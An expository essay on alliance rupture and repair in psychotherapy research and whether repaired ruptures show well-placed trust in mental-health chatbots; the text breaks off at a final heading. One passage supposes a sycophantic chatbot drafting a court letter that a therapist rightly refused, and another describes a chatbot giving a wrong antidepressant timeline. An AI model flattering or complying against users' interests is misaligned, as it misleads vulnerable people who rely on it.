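# Rupture and repair in the working alliance as a test of trust in mental-health chatbots

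## The working alliance and the chatbots now scored on it

In psychotherapy research, the working alliance is how far a client and therapist agree on their goals and how to reach them, together with the bond between them. Alliances sometimes break down, even over a clumsy remark. Researchers call the breakdown a rupture and the recovery a repair, and have studied for decades whether clients who get through ruptures end up better off. Many people have started to discuss their mental health with chatbots, and psychologists have begun to give these users adapted versions of the alliance questionnaires used in therapy.

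For example, a woman who has felt low for months tells a chatbot about an argument with her sister. It replies with a list of ways to keep difficult relatives at a distance. She types that it has misunderstood her, and that she misses her sister and wants to ring her. The chatbot apologises, restates the problem as she put it, and helps her plan the call. She opens the app again the next evening.

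If she had gone back to a human therapist, a clinician might well take it as a good sign, because the two of them had repaired a problem between them and she still thought the work worth doing. Her return to a chatbot could mean that she trusts it, or only that it is free and available at eleven at night. If she does trust it, her trust may be misplaced. Trust is well placed when it matches what the system can reliably do, and a good apology may be poor evidence of that.

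### Bordin's model

Most research on the alliance goes back to Bordin (1979), *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance*. New psychotherapies were appearing faster than anyone could test them, and Bordin wanted one concept that researchers could apply to them all. He drew on psychoanalysis, where earlier writers had described an alliance between the analyst and the rational part of the patient, and had stressed the real relationship between analyst and patient. He combined these ideas into an alliance with goals, tasks and bonds as its three features.

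Goals are what client and therapist agree the therapy is for. Suppose a depressed man blames his depression entirely on his boss. A psychodynamic therapist would hope to agree with him that his own ways of thinking and acting add to his misery, and that the aim is to examine them. A behaviour therapist might agree with him on a much narrower goal, such as seeing friends twice a week. Bordin noticed that circumstances limit which goals a person can take up, since someone without enough to eat has little use for trying to change himself.

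Tasks are what the patient and therapist each do to reach the goal. In Bordin's example from depression, the therapist asks the patient to act in ways that will draw a warm response from other people, and may rehearse this with him. The patient might practise a phone call to an old friend. Bordin was convinced that such a task helps only to the extent that the therapist can link it vividly to the patient's own sense of what is wrong. If the patient cannot see why he is practising phone calls, he and his therapist may agree on the goal but not on the task.

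The bond is harder to define. Bordin wrote that every therapy involves some basic trust, but that the kind of trust varies with the work. The depressed man needs one kind to hand over a daily record of what he did, including the days when he stayed in bed and rang nobody. He needs another kind with a therapist who tells him frankly how he comes across. Bordin did not think either bond had to be stronger than the other.

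He thought the model could be stated in "universally applicable" terms. In his view, every form of therapy contains a working alliance, and a therapy works partly, perhaps entirely, because that alliance is strong. Its strength depends on how well the demands of the particular therapy suit the therapist and the client. He also expected the concept to fit a student and a teacher, a community group and its leader, and, with a slight stretch, a child and a parent.

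The definition doesn't mention a clinic, so it is not absurd to apply it to a chatbot. But it involves two parties, a person who seeks change and someone who offers to help with it. Zilcha-Mano and Muran (2024), in *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture*, point out that Bordin put more weight than his predecessors on mutuality and less on the patient's adherence to the therapist's agenda. A chatbot that works towards whatever the user types has hardly agreed to anything, because it doesn't decline a goal or argue for a different one, as a therapist can.

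Bordin remarks in a footnote to his essay that prison staff and inmates usually form an alliance too, an understanding that they will get through their time together with as little upset as possible. They cooperate without either side changing. A pleasant, undemanding relationship with a chatbot could be an alliance of that sort, and a user who enjoys it might rate it highly.

Bordin knew in 1979 that the claim went well beyond the evidence. His direct support consisted of a doctoral thesis and a follow-up of forty-two patients, all in psychoanalytic kinds of treatment. He wrote that broader evidence would have to wait for a measure of the alliance that worked across therapies.

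### The questionnaire and the correlation

Adam Horvath and Leslie Greenberg built that measure, the Working Alliance Inventory (WAI), in the 1980s. Raue, Castonguay and Goldfried (1993) distinguished it from most alliance scales of the period, which used a psychodynamic definition of the alliance. The WAI has a subscale for each of Bordin's three features. The client rates, for instance, how far she and the therapist agree on what she should work on (goal), whether their way of tackling her problem seems right to her (task), and whether they respect each other (bond). Therapists and outside observers have their own versions.

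Many studies now use a short form, the WAI-SR, with four items for each subscale. The client answers each item on a scale from 1 (seldom) to 5 (always), and researchers report the sum or the average. A client can score differently on each subscale. One who averages 4.5 on the bond and 2 on tasks likes her therapist but doubts the method. The client's form records only her own view. An item in alliance questionnaires on whether the therapist is genuinely concerned for her welfare measures her belief in that concern, which could be wrong.

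*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 independent samples, with more than 30,000 patients, from studies published between 1978 and 2017. Higher alliance scores were associated with better outcomes, with a correlation of 0.278 (95% confidence interval 0.256 to 0.299).

Squaring the correlation of 0.278 gives about 0.08, so differences in alliance account for roughly 8% of the differences in how clients fare. If both measures follow a normal curve, a client with an above-average alliance has about a 59% chance of an above-average outcome, compared with 41% for a client with a below-average alliance. Alliance scores are therefore a weak guide to any one client's outcome.

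The strength of the link also varies a good deal between samples. Flückiger and colleagues attribute about 71% of this variation to true differences rather than chance. The link was weaker, around 0.15, among people in treatment for substance use or eating disorders. It was stronger when researchers measured the alliance near the end of therapy (0.30) than in the first five sessions (0.22), as one would expect when alliance and outcome are measured close together in time.

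A client who is already recovering may come to like her therapist for that reason, so a correlation between alliance and outcome does not by itself show that the alliance helps. Across 66 studies, Flückiger and colleagues compared the plain correlation with one adjusted for factors such as the client's state at intake and early improvement. The correlation fell only from 0.25 to 0.22, a difference that was not statistically significant. This makes it less likely that the alliance is merely a by-product of early gains, but it does not settle the matter, since nobody can ethically assign clients at random to a bad alliance.

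In 23 samples of people who had therapy over the internet, by e-mail, by video or by phone, the correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.275, almost the same as in face-to-face therapy. The search for studies ended in April 2017, years before the release of ChatGPT, so none of these clients was talking to a modern chatbot. The result is good evidence that an alliance can matter when therapist and client are not in the same room, but it leaves open whether one can matter without a therapist.

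### Three kinds of chatbot

"Mental-health chatbot" is a loose term that covers different kinds of program, and the differences affect what a rupture could be. The early versions of Woebot and Wysa were mostly scripted. Their developers wrote the messages in advance and arranged them in decision trees, so a user's answer determined which message came next. A program like that could send the woman with the sister down the wrong branch, and any apology she got would have been written before she opened the app. Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, report that reviews of these programs had mixed results but on the whole found less depression and distress among users. Some mental-health chatbots still follow rules of this kind, but makers of newer ones, and of updated versions of the old ones, advertise language models,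 which are trained on enormous amounts of text and compose each reply afresh.

General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are language models made for any task. They were not designed as therapy, and Bernaerts and colleagues note that they have not been adequately validated for it. They are still the chatbots people mostly use for mental-health support. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the same researchers surveyed 349 people in Belgium who had turned to chatbots for this support. In the sample, 96% of the students and 87% of the general public used ChatGPT.

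Purpose-built chatbots also run on language models, but their developers train and restrict them for mental-health support. The best known is Therabot, which its makers at Dartmouth College trained on cognitive behavioural therapy techniques. In its first randomised trial, four weeks of use reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders, and participants also reported an alliance with it. Reviews of AI chatbots for mental health as a group disagree about how well they work. The most encouraging trial tested a product that few people have used, while the assistants in everyday use lack that kind of testing, so evidence about trust in one kind of chatbot cannot simply be applied to the other.

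In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, one in ten used chatbots for emotional support (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Only about half of the adults used chatbots at all, so this is around a fifth of chatbot users. The share depends heavily on who is surveyed and how the question is worded. In a survey of more than 24,000 secondary students in England, just 2.7% used chatbots for this purpose, and nearly all of them were also getting help elsewhere (Dolan, 2026, *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*).

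Using a chatbot alongside other help complicates any study of outcomes, because an improvement may come from the other help. This overlap also appears among the Belgian students. Of the 73 who had used a chatbot for support, 42 were or had been in psychological treatment, and 35 of those 42 had not told their therapist or counsellor about the chatbot.

Asked why they used a chatbot, 63% of the students chose its constant availability, 47% said it was easier to talk to than a real person, and only a quarter chose the good support it gave. Most of them rarely used it for this purpose, about one in ten did so weekly, and none did so every day. This was a small convenience sample of psychology students, so the percentages may not hold for other groups. Still, the answers show how a person, such as the woman who came back, might return to a chatbot for reasons unrelated to a repaired alliance.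 They also suggest that the regular users needed for a study of repair may be a minority.

### The argument in four premises

In Bordin's terms, the woman and the chatbot disagreed about a goal, because the reply was aimed at distance from her sister and she wanted contact. Zilcha-Mano and Muran's definition of a rupture includes such disagreement, along with a loss of trust or respect. *The role of interpersonal coordination dynamics in alliance rupture and repair processes* (Høgenhaug, Kongerslev and Kjaersdam Telléus, 2024) adopts a definition in which a repair has taken place once the bond is restored and the two parties have resumed work on tasks and goals. By that standard her exchange looks like a repair, at least on the surface. Concluding from this that she is right to trust the chatbot requires an argument with four premises.

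1. Repair goes with better outcomes in therapy. Clients who get past a rupture with a human therapist tend to do better than clients who do not.
2. Users form something like a working alliance with a chatbot. There is some agreement on goals and tasks, and some bond, for a rupture to damage.
3. Researchers can observe the ruptures and repairs in that alliance over a series of sessions, and can tell a repair from a mere change of subject or from a user who has given up on being understood.
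4. A repaired rupture shows well-placed trust. When the woman comes back after the apology, her return is evidence that the chatbot can do what she relies on it for.

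## What counts as a rupture and what counts as a repair

All four premises depend on being able to recognise a rupture, and a repair, in a real conversation. Most researchers work from the definition that Jeremy Safran, J. Christopher Muran and Catherine Eubanks developed from Bordin's model over some thirty years. *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues, 2026) gives its current form, which defines a rupture as a breakdown in client and therapist's collaboration on the tasks or goals of therapy, or a strain in their emotional bond. Muran (2019), in *Confessions of a New York rupture researcher*, calls the word "memorable and misleading". It suggests a heated argument, but a rupture may involve only a client no longer volunteering anything.

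### Resistance, disagreement and bad moods

Psychoanalysts already used the word "resistance" for a patient's not going along with treatment, which places the problem in the patient. Muran lists resistance among the concepts that overlap with rupture and confuse people about what rupture means. He and Safran always held that patient and therapist both produce a rupture, the therapist often without noticing. Suppose Marta, who worries constantly, comes to a session without the worry diary her therapist asked her to keep. A therapist who thinks in terms of resistance will wonder what is holding Marta back, while one who thinks in terms of rupture will also wonder how she herself introduced the diary and whether Marta ever wanted it.

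Safran and Muran also had a deeper account, in which client and therapist each want both to assert themselves and to stay connected, and a rupture happens when those wants conflict. This part of the theory probably doesn't apply to a chatbot, which has no evident wishes that could conflict with the user's. The simpler part, about goals, tasks and bond, requires only that the user finds the work or the relationship going wrong and that the program contributed to it.

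Ordinary disagreement is harder to separate from rupture because researchers have not been consistent. *Rupture in a Wicked and Wonderful World* (Muran, Eubanks and Wallner Samstag, 2022) counts "any disagreement" about tasks or goals as a rupture, but *Renegotiating tasks or goals as rupture repair* (Muran, Eubanks and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes disagreeing from having difficulty collaborating. A client who says she would rather start with her sleep than with her mother, and argues it out with her therapist, is still collaborating, whereas one who says yes only to be agreeable is not.

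The narrower definition is better because the broader one would count every small negotiation as a rupture and every settled one as a repair. Any chatbot that lets users choose the topic would then be credited with many repairs. The case of the woman who wanted to ring her sister only just meets the narrower definition, because for a moment she and the chatbot were not working on the same thing.

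A patient who arrives miserable after a sleepless night may still work hard for the whole session. His mood is part of a rupture only if it distances him from the therapist or the work, and an onlooker can't always tell whether it has. *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders* (Schenk, Fürer and colleagues, 2020) includes part of a session with a sixteen-year-old who has borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by unstable moods and relationships. The patient feels "not good", doesn't know why, and says almost nothing in reply to each question. Schenk and colleagues label most of these answers as ruptures, but the patient then mentions feeling empty, which might explain the short answers without any rupture. The therapist wonders aloud whether all the questions feel like pressure. This is a sensible question because only the patient knows whether the short answers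 have anything to do with the therapist.

### Withdrawal and confrontation

Researchers divide ruptures into withdrawals and confrontations. In a withdrawal, the client or therapist moves away from the other or from the work. In a confrontation, one of them moves against the other or the work. Muran, Eubanks and Wallner Samstag see each as a trade-off, in which someone who withdraws protects the relationship but doesn't say what she wants, while someone who confronts says what she wants but risks the relationship.

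The usual tool for identifying ruptures and repairs is the Rupture Resolution Rating System (3RS), a manual for observers who watch recordings of sessions. It lists seven markers of withdrawal and seven of confrontation. The examples here are invented.

| Marker | What a client might do or say |
|---|---|
| **Withdrawal** | |
| Denial | "Nothing's bothering me," when she is plainly upset |
| Minimal response | "Fine." "Dunno." |
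| Abstract communication | Talks about why people in general fear intimacy when the subject was her own fear |
| Avoidant storytelling or change of topic | Tells a long story about a colleague's divorce when the therapist asks about her marriage |
| Deference and appeasement | "You're the expert, I'll do whatever you think" |
| Split between content and feeling | Laughs while she describes a humiliation |
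| Self-criticism or hopelessness | "There's no point, I ruin everything I try" |
| **Confrontation** | |
| Complaint about the therapist | "You never listen to what I tell you" |
| Complaint about the activities | "These breathing exercises are silly" |
| Complaint about the arrangements | "Fifty minutes a week is no use to me" |
| Complaint about progress | "Ten weeks and I feel exactly the same" |
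| Rejecting the therapist's intervention | "No, that isn't it at all" |
| Defending herself against the therapist | "I did try, whatever you may think" |
| Trying to control or pressure the therapist | "Just tell me whether to leave him" |

A single episode can contain both kinds of rupture, confrontation and withdrawal. Muran describes a young woman who came to her session excited that the singer M.I.A. had made an obscene gesture during the Super Bowl half-time show. Her therapist hadn't heard about it. She told him he didn't care about the things that mattered to her, and cut off his first attempt to understand. When he admitted he was hesitant to say anything, she drew back, afraid he would reject her for her anger. He acknowledged that he had disappointed her and asked about the fear. In time she could tell him that he sometimes failed to take her seriously.

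The markers transfer to chatbots with little rewording. Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, wrote 21 short scenarios in which a user talks to a chatbot, and these covered all fourteen markers. A complaint about the therapist, for example, became a complaint about the chatbot. Some markers must be harder to detect in typed text, though, such as a user laughing while describing a humiliation.

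### Ten strategies for repair

A repair restores the collaboration or bond that the rupture damaged. The 3RS lists ten strategies a therapist may use for this. Some, which Muran calls immediate, address the rupture at once so that the work can continue. The others, which he calls expressive but are easier to think of as exploratory, make the rupture itself the topic of discussion.

The therapist can use five immediate strategies. She may clear up a misunderstanding, often in a single exchange ("What I meant was..."), change the task or the goal, or explain what a task is for. She may also tell the client that his guardedness makes sense, which the manual describes as validating a defensive posture. Finally, she may steer him back to the subject he has just avoided.

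Muran, Eubanks and colleagues worked with a panel of experts in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) to identify three ways a therapist can repair a rupture by changing or defending a task. If she senses that a client dreads an exercise, she can alter it without discussing the change. She can ask what got in the way and design a new task with the client. Or she can explain the original task better, and if the client then accepts it, the rupture ends without any change to the task.

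The five exploratory strategies take longer. The therapist may invite the client to say what he thinks and feels about her or the therapy, disclose her own experience of the conversation ("I have the feeling we're stuck"), or acknowledge her part in what went wrong. She may also connect the rupture to a pattern between the two of them, or to one in the client's other relationships. The general technique is called metacommunication, which means talking about the conversation while it is going on.

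Marta says she hasn't done her diary and that it felt like having her homework marked. This is a mild confrontation because she is complaining about an activity.

In the immediate version, Marta's therapist replies that she can see why a teacher would feel that way. She explains that she wanted to find out what time of day the worry is worst, and that nobody was going to grade anything. She asks whether it would be easier for Marta to leave herself a voice message on the bus home, and Marta thinks it would. They agree on what she will record, and within two minutes they are talking about her week.

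In the exploratory version, the therapist sets the diary aside and asks Marta what it was like to be given it. Marta answers that it felt as if she was being checked up on. The therapist admits that she introduced the diary quickly the week before without asking Marta's opinion, and wonders whether Marta had wanted to object. Marta says she had, but she never objects. She says yes and then doesn't do what she agreed to, and she does the same with her head teacher. The therapist points out that Marta has just objected to someone's face. They then return to how to keep track of the worry, and Marta herself suggests the voice messages.

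Both versions end with Marta and her therapist working together on a task she accepts, so both are repairs. Only the longer one reveals an earlier rupture. Marta had said yes the week before out of deference, which was a withdrawal that nobody noticed.

There is little evidence that exploring a rupture is better than renegotiating quickly. Muran, Eubanks and colleagues think that a quick renegotiation can change a client as much as an exploration does, because she finds that another person will accommodate her. In the twelve sessions they examined from six CBT cases, therapists mixed their strategies in many different orders. The researchers had picked those sessions because they contained a rupture or a repair, so we cannot tell from them which mixture works best. Boswell, Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training*, conclude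 more broadly that the field lacks precise evidence on which strategy suits which type of rupture.

A strategy is only an attempt at repair. The trial protocol *Mentalization-based treatment versus bona fide treatment for patients with borderline personality disorder* explains that 3RS coders note each strategy and separately rate, from 1 to 5, how well the therapist and client resolved their ruptures. They also rate how far the therapist caused the ruptures or made them worse. The separate resolution score matters a great deal for chatbots, because they can easily apologize whenever a user sounds annoyed, and whether the apology worked depends on what the user does next.

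### Detecting ruptures

The simplest way to find out whether there was a rupture is to ask. Clients or therapists fill out the Post-Session Questionnaire (PSQ) as soon as a session ends, reporting whether there was any tension, misunderstanding, conflict or disagreement between the two of them. Those who answer yes also rate how tense or upset they felt. The form takes a minute and can reveal strain that nobody else could see.

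It also relies on people noticing a rupture and admitting to it. Marta might well have ticked no after her third session. Muran recalls an early study in which patients whose interpersonal problem was being too friendly and submissive reported better alliances than other patients. He asks whether such questionnaires measure alliance or compliance.

Trained observers using the 3RS don't depend on the client's candour, but their method takes a lot of work. In *Pattern formation, ruptures, and repairs in treatments of personality disorders*, a series of case studies, two raters trained for about fifty hours before coding and then met every week to settle their differences. They agreed closely on withdrawal and on repair (a weighted kappa of 0.84 for each, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). They agreed less on confrontation (0.69), although one would expect it to be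 easier to see.

Observers find many more ruptures than clients report. In eight studies that Muran collected, between 25% and 68% of cases contained a rupture, according to clients' questionnaires. In two studies based on observers, coders found withdrawal in every session, and confrontation in 91% of sessions with the 3RS but 43% with a different scale. Observers' figures also vary with the clients. Schenk and colleagues report at least one rupture in 72% of sessions across the whole treatment of ten adolescents with borderline personality disorder.

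If withdrawal appears in every session, some of it must be the minor evasiveness found in any conversation, so a count of markers alone doesn't mean much. 3RS coders therefore also rate how much the markers affected the alliance. In the case series, raters counted a stretch of a session as a rupture only if it scored 3 or more out of 5.

The PSQ and the 3RS measure ruptures directly. Many studies instead infer them from an alliance questionnaire such as the WAI, which clients fill in after each session. Researchers treat a sharp fall in a client's score as a rupture and a recovery as its repair, though they disagree about how sharp the fall must be. This method is cheap and works with thousands of clients, and it does detect some real ruptures. But Babl and colleagues warn that it can miss withdrawals, as well as ruptures that client and therapist repair within the session.

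Comparing alliance scores would miss both the rupture and the repair in Marta's case. Suppose she left her third session having agreed to a diary she didn't want, but liked her therapist as much as ever and rated the alliance 4.3 out of 5. In the fourth session she complained, they sorted it out, and she rated it 4.4. The two scores alone would show a slight improvement. *Comparing two methods of identifying alliance rupture events* (Coutinho, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2014) reports that observers coding 201 recorded sessions from 38 patient-therapist pairs found more ruptures with the 3RS than the WAI detected. A score can also fall without a rupture, for instance because the client had a dreadful day and rated everything low.

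The woman and the chatbot repaired their rupture within a few minutes. An alliance questionnaire at the end of that evening or month would probably have missed the rupture and the repair, but both appear in the transcript. This gives studies of chatbots an advantage over studies of therapists, whose sessions have to be recorded specially.

### Four hard cases

A client politely agrees with everything her therapist proposes, thanks him, and never comes back. If her agreement hid a doubt about him or the work, this was a withdrawal rupture that nobody repaired. *Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes clients who become more polite and compliant after feeling misunderstood or let down. Her leaving alone doesn't prove there was a rupture, since she may have felt better, moved house or run out of money. An observer might notice her deference in the recording,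 but the alliance scores won't show a drop, because there is no later score and her last one may have been excellent. Ruptures like this are even harder to identify with a chatbot, because users come and go all the time and someone who is fed up can close the app without being polite first.

A rupture can occur even when a therapist is right to refuse a request. Suppose a client asks her therapist to write to a court that her ex-husband is dangerous, and he refuses because he has never met the man. If she accepts his reasons, they have had a disagreement but not a rupture. If she accuses him of not being on her side, or goes silent for the rest of the hour, there is a rupture even though he has done nothing wrong, because the term describes the state of the alliance and doesn't assign blame. He can repair it without writing the letter, by explaining his reasons and taking her disappointment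 seriously.

Language models are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this is inaccurate or against the users' own interests. A sycophantic chatbot in the therapist's place might simply draft the letter. The client would be pleased, and a coder could record that the chatbot had changed the task and that collaboration had resumed. This would meet the definition of a repair, but it would also be a serious failure. Coders therefore have to judge whether the chatbot should have given way, as well as whether the user was satisfied.

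Lee and colleagues distinguish a relational rupture from the kind of breakdown that designers of voice assistants worry about, where a system misunderstands a request or gives unhelpful information and the task stalls. For example, a user might ask a chatbot how soon her new antidepressant should start to help, and be told that she'll feel the difference in a day or two, when these drugs usually take weeks. If she spots the error, corrects it and carries on, only a task breakdown has occurred. It becomes a rupture if she starts to doubt that the chatbot is any use to her, or feels that it isn't taking her seriously. If she never notices the error, there is no rupture, but she now trusts the chatbot on a point where it was wrong. A user can therefore have no ruptures with a chatbot and still have a good deal of misplaced trust in it.

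If the service goes down just as a user has begun to describe an assault, the outage itself is a technical fault rather than a rupture, because neither party has moved away from or against the other. But if she comes back an hour later hurt that the reply never came, or answers in single words, the bond is strained, and restoring the connection hasn't repaired it. A therapist whose line dropped during a remote session would call back and ask how she was. Researchers who have only the transcript will see a message with no reply, and will need the server's records to know that the chatbot was the one that stopped.

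## Whether repaired ruptures predict better outcomes in human therapy

People who write about ruptures often treat three different claims as one. Suppose a therapist sees three clients with similar depression. Ana's alliance with him stays smooth throughout. Ben has a rupture with him in week four, and they repair it. Carla has a rupture with him over a similar issue, and they never repair it.

If ruptures go with worse outcomes, clients who have them, repaired or not, should do worse on average than clients who have none. If repair goes with better outcomes, clients whose ruptures are repaired should do better than clients whose ruptures are not. A bolder claim is that clients with repaired ruptures do better than clients who had no rupture. Each claim needs its own comparison, because evidence for one may not support the others.

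The argument about the woman and her chatbot depends only on the claim about Ben and Carla. But the bolder claim gives the idea of repair much of its appeal, because a client who gets through a rupture might learn something about relationships that she wouldn't learn in therapy without one. If that were also true of chatbots, one that upset its users and then repaired the relationship could, oddly, be better for them than one that never upset them.

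### Ruptures and worse outcomes

In July 2026, Babl and colleagues published the first meta-analysis of studies that measured ruptures directly, with the PSQ or the 3RS. Clients with more ruptures, or worse ones, had poorer outcomes. The correlation was −0.21 (95% confidence interval about −0.29 to −0.13), somewhat weaker than the correlation between alliance and outcome.

The figure comes from four studies with 301 clients in total. Another 23 studies met all the other criteria, but their authors had not reported how ruptures correlated with outcome. If researchers are more likely to report a correlation when they find one, the average is too high. Babl and colleagues checked for this with a funnel plot, a graph that should look lopsided when small studies with weak results are missing. They saw no sign of it, but a funnel plot of only four studies can't reveal much.

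Those four studies supplied 18 correlations, 12 of them from Gersh and colleagues' study of 44 young people with borderline personality disorder. Observers coded ruptures in sessions 3, 9 and 15. Clients with more ruptures in session 3 made less progress in their social lives. In session 15, more ruptures went with more social progress (0.30) but less improvement in borderline symptoms (−0.43). Late ruptures may mean something different from early ones, or the correlations may be unstable because the sample was small.

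The largest of the four is a 2009 study by Muran, Safran and colleagues, who gave 128 clients with personality disorders one of three time-limited therapies. The clients filled in the PSQ during the first six sessions. Those who reported more intense early ruptures were getting on worse with other people at the end of therapy (−0.35). Early ruptures had a weaker link with symptoms such as depression (−0.15). A client who clashes with her therapist early on may simply be someone who clashes with people, and this possibility also complicates the research on repair.

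*Session-to-Session Effects of Alliance Ruptures in Outpatient CBT* (Rubel, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues, 2018) uses much more data, from 1,210 patients who had 38,994 sessions with 147 therapists in training at a single outpatient clinic. After each session, patient and therapist separately answered the PSQ's question about tension on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (constantly), and the researchers counted any answer above 1 as a rupture. Patients reported ruptures in 8.5% of sessions and therapists in 34.4%. Patients also filled in a short symptom checklist just before the next session, so the researchers could compare their symptoms after sessions with and without a rupture.

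After adjusting for the patient's current symptoms, a rupture predicted slightly more symptoms at the next session (a standardised coefficient of 0.06, where 0 means no relationship) and a somewhat weaker alliance (−0.10). Patients who often reported ruptures also finished therapy with more symptoms than patients who had started at the same level but reported few (0.19). The intensity of the rupture made no detectable difference.

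These results are in the same direction as the meta-analysis's and come from four times as many people. The association between ruptures and worse outcomes is therefore reasonably well supported, though modest.

### Repaired and unrepaired ruptures

In *Repairing Alliance Ruptures*, Safran, Muran and Eubanks-Carter (2011) carried out the first meta-analysis of repair. They found three studies they could combine (Stiles and colleagues, 2004; Strauss and colleagues, 2006; Stevens and colleagues, 2007), with 148 clients in total. The correlation between repair and outcome was 0.24 (interval 0.09 to 0.39).

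All three teams inferred ruptures and repairs from alliance scores. They looked for a V-shaped pattern, a sharp fall followed by a recovery, but defined it differently.

| Study | Clients | What counted as a rupture and repair | Correlation with outcome | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiles and colleagues | 79, with depression | A V shape in the alliance scores | 0.19 | −0.04 to 0.39 |
| Stevens and colleagues | 44, with personality disorders | A drop of at least one point on the WAI, then a return to within a quarter of a point in three to five sessions | 0.26 | −0.03 to 0.50 |
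| Strauss and colleagues | 25, with avoidant or obsessive-compulsive personality disorder | Swings at least as large as the average standard deviation of the scores | 0.39 | 0.03 to 0.66 |

Only the smallest study has an interval that excludes zero, and the correlation is smaller in studies with more clients. Three studies are too few to establish a trend, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Still, the same pattern would be expected if small studies were published mainly when their results were striking.

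It is also unclear how much we can learn about Ben and Carla from these studies. The three teams compared the outcomes of clients with a V and clients without one. Those without one include people like Carla, whose alliance dropped and stayed down, and people like Ana, whose alliance never dropped. A correlation of 0.24 therefore mixes the effect of having a repaired rupture rather than an unrepaired one with the effect of having a repaired rupture rather than none.

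Eubanks, Muran and Safran (2019) had far more data for their updated *Repairing Alliance Ruptures*. They pooled 11 studies with 1,314 patients and found a correlation of 0.29 (interval 0.10 to 0.47). They say they compared patients whose ruptures were repaired with patients whose ruptures were not, as in the example of Ben and Carla. But Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018), a summary of the same meta-analysis, describes the second group as patients with unresolved ruptures or no ruptures.

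The two descriptions can't both be exact. The summary's version is plausible, because some of the pooled studies inferred ruptures from alliance scores, as the three earlier ones did. If it is right, the comparison group includes clients like Ana, who tend to do well, and this probably narrows the gap. The true difference between clients like Ben and clients like Carla could then be larger than 0.29.

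In a 2009 study by Muran's team, clients who reported that their early ruptures had been resolved were less likely to drop out of therapy (0.29). Safran and colleagues left this study out of their meta-analysis because it asked clients about repairs within a session, whereas the other studies inferred repairs across several sessions. Dropout is one kind of outcome, but clients can complete therapy without becoming less depressed.

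In the newest review, *Alliance Rupture–Repair and Treatment Outcome in Youth Psychotherapy*, Bengardi, Eubanks and Cirasola (2025) searched for studies published up to March 2024 and found six. They conclude that successful repair is associated with better outcomes and fewer dropouts among adolescents. They did not calculate a pooled correlation, which was sensible because 5,640 of the 5,723 participants came from one study. The other five studies had 83 participants between them, and one of those was a study of a single client. They rated three of the six studies as good in quality and the rest as medium to low.

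### What a correlation of 0.29 amounts to

The correlation between repair and client outcomes is 0.29, so repair accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes, about the same as the alliance as a whole.

Researchers often turn such a correlation into a pair of success rates, because 8% sounds negligible. They add half the correlation to 50% for clients who repaired their ruptures and subtract it for those who did not, which here gives 64.5% and 35.5%. With 200 clients in each group, 129 of those who repaired their ruptures would do well, compared with 71 of those who did not.

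The conversion assumes that the two groups are the same size, that exactly half of all clients do well, and that doing well is a yes-or-no outcome. Real studies rarely meet any of these conditions. In the study by Strauss and colleagues, 56% of clients had a repaired rupture, and the outcomes were scores on symptom scales. If outcomes instead follow a normal curve, the gap that Eubanks and colleagues report (0.62 standard deviations) puts about 62% of the repaired group and 38% of the other group above the overall midpoint. The corresponding figure for the alliance was lower, 59% for a similar correlation, because that calculation also treated the alliance as a sliding scale and split it in the middle.

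The width of the interval matters more than the choice of conversion. At the lower end, a correlation of 0.10 gives success rates of 55% and 45%, a difference a therapist wouldn't notice among her own clients. At the upper end, 0.47 gives roughly 73% and 27%, as large a gap as one could hope for in this field. Eleven studies are too few to show which is closer to the true effect.

These percentages describe two groups of people who may have differed before any rupture, so they don't give the chance that a particular client will do well if her therapist repairs the next one.

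### Is a repaired rupture better than none?

Drug and Alcohol Findings calls it an "intriguing possibility" that clients benefit more from resolved ruptures than from relationships without ruptures. The evidence is mostly that clients with V-shaped curves did somewhat better than everyone else, including clients like Ana.

Stevens and colleagues' study contributes a correlation of 0.26 to the 2011 meta-analysis, but Schenk and colleagues report that Stevens's team found no association between V-shaped patterns and outcome. The two accounts are compatible, because a correlation of 0.26 is not statistically significant with 44 clients.

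The V-shaped pattern can also appear without a rupture or repair. A score can fall for other reasons, and an unusually low score tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, which then looks like a repair. This is called regression to the mean. Chen and colleagues (2016) inferred ruptures from drops in alliance scores and found that the alliance was better at the session after a rupture, but they suspected that this was an artefact of their definition.

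To have a V on the chart, a client must also stay in therapy long enough to score high, drop and rise again. Clients who quit after the drop are therefore not in the V group, and those who persist may well be more likely to recover whether or not anything was repaired.

Data from Rubel and colleagues' clinic count against the stronger claim that getting through a rupture is better than never having one. About half of the patients never reported a rupture, and those who reported ruptures more often had worse outcomes. Among patients with ruptures, those who felt on average that these were better repaired finished therapy with more symptoms (a coefficient of 0.17), even after the researchers adjusted for how ill they were at the start. With 3,320 ruptures on record, the data should show some sign of a benefit if there were one.

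Rubel and colleagues suggest a reason why repaired ruptures might not predict better outcomes. Their patients had CBT, in which the therapist repairs a rupture to get back to the exercises, so a long series of ruptures and repairs may mean that none of the repairs lasted. They suggest that the same series might be a sign of progress in therapies that focus on the ruptures themselves. This explanation is reasonable but untested, and it would mean that repaired ruptures predict better outcomes only in a minority of therapies.

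Zilcha-Mano and Muran also expect the value of repair to differ from client to client. They sort clients into three types by how well the clients handle strains with other people. For clients with severe trouble in relationships, repairing ruptures should be the main work of therapy. Clients who manage but struggle should get it as an addition to another treatment. Clients who already get on well with others need no special repair work, because they will have few ruptures, which a brief explanation will usually settle. For these clients, a smooth alliance is a good sign, and there is no reason to disturb it. Zilcha-Mano and Muran acknowledge that nobody has tested the scheme directly.

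### Clients who were getting better anyway

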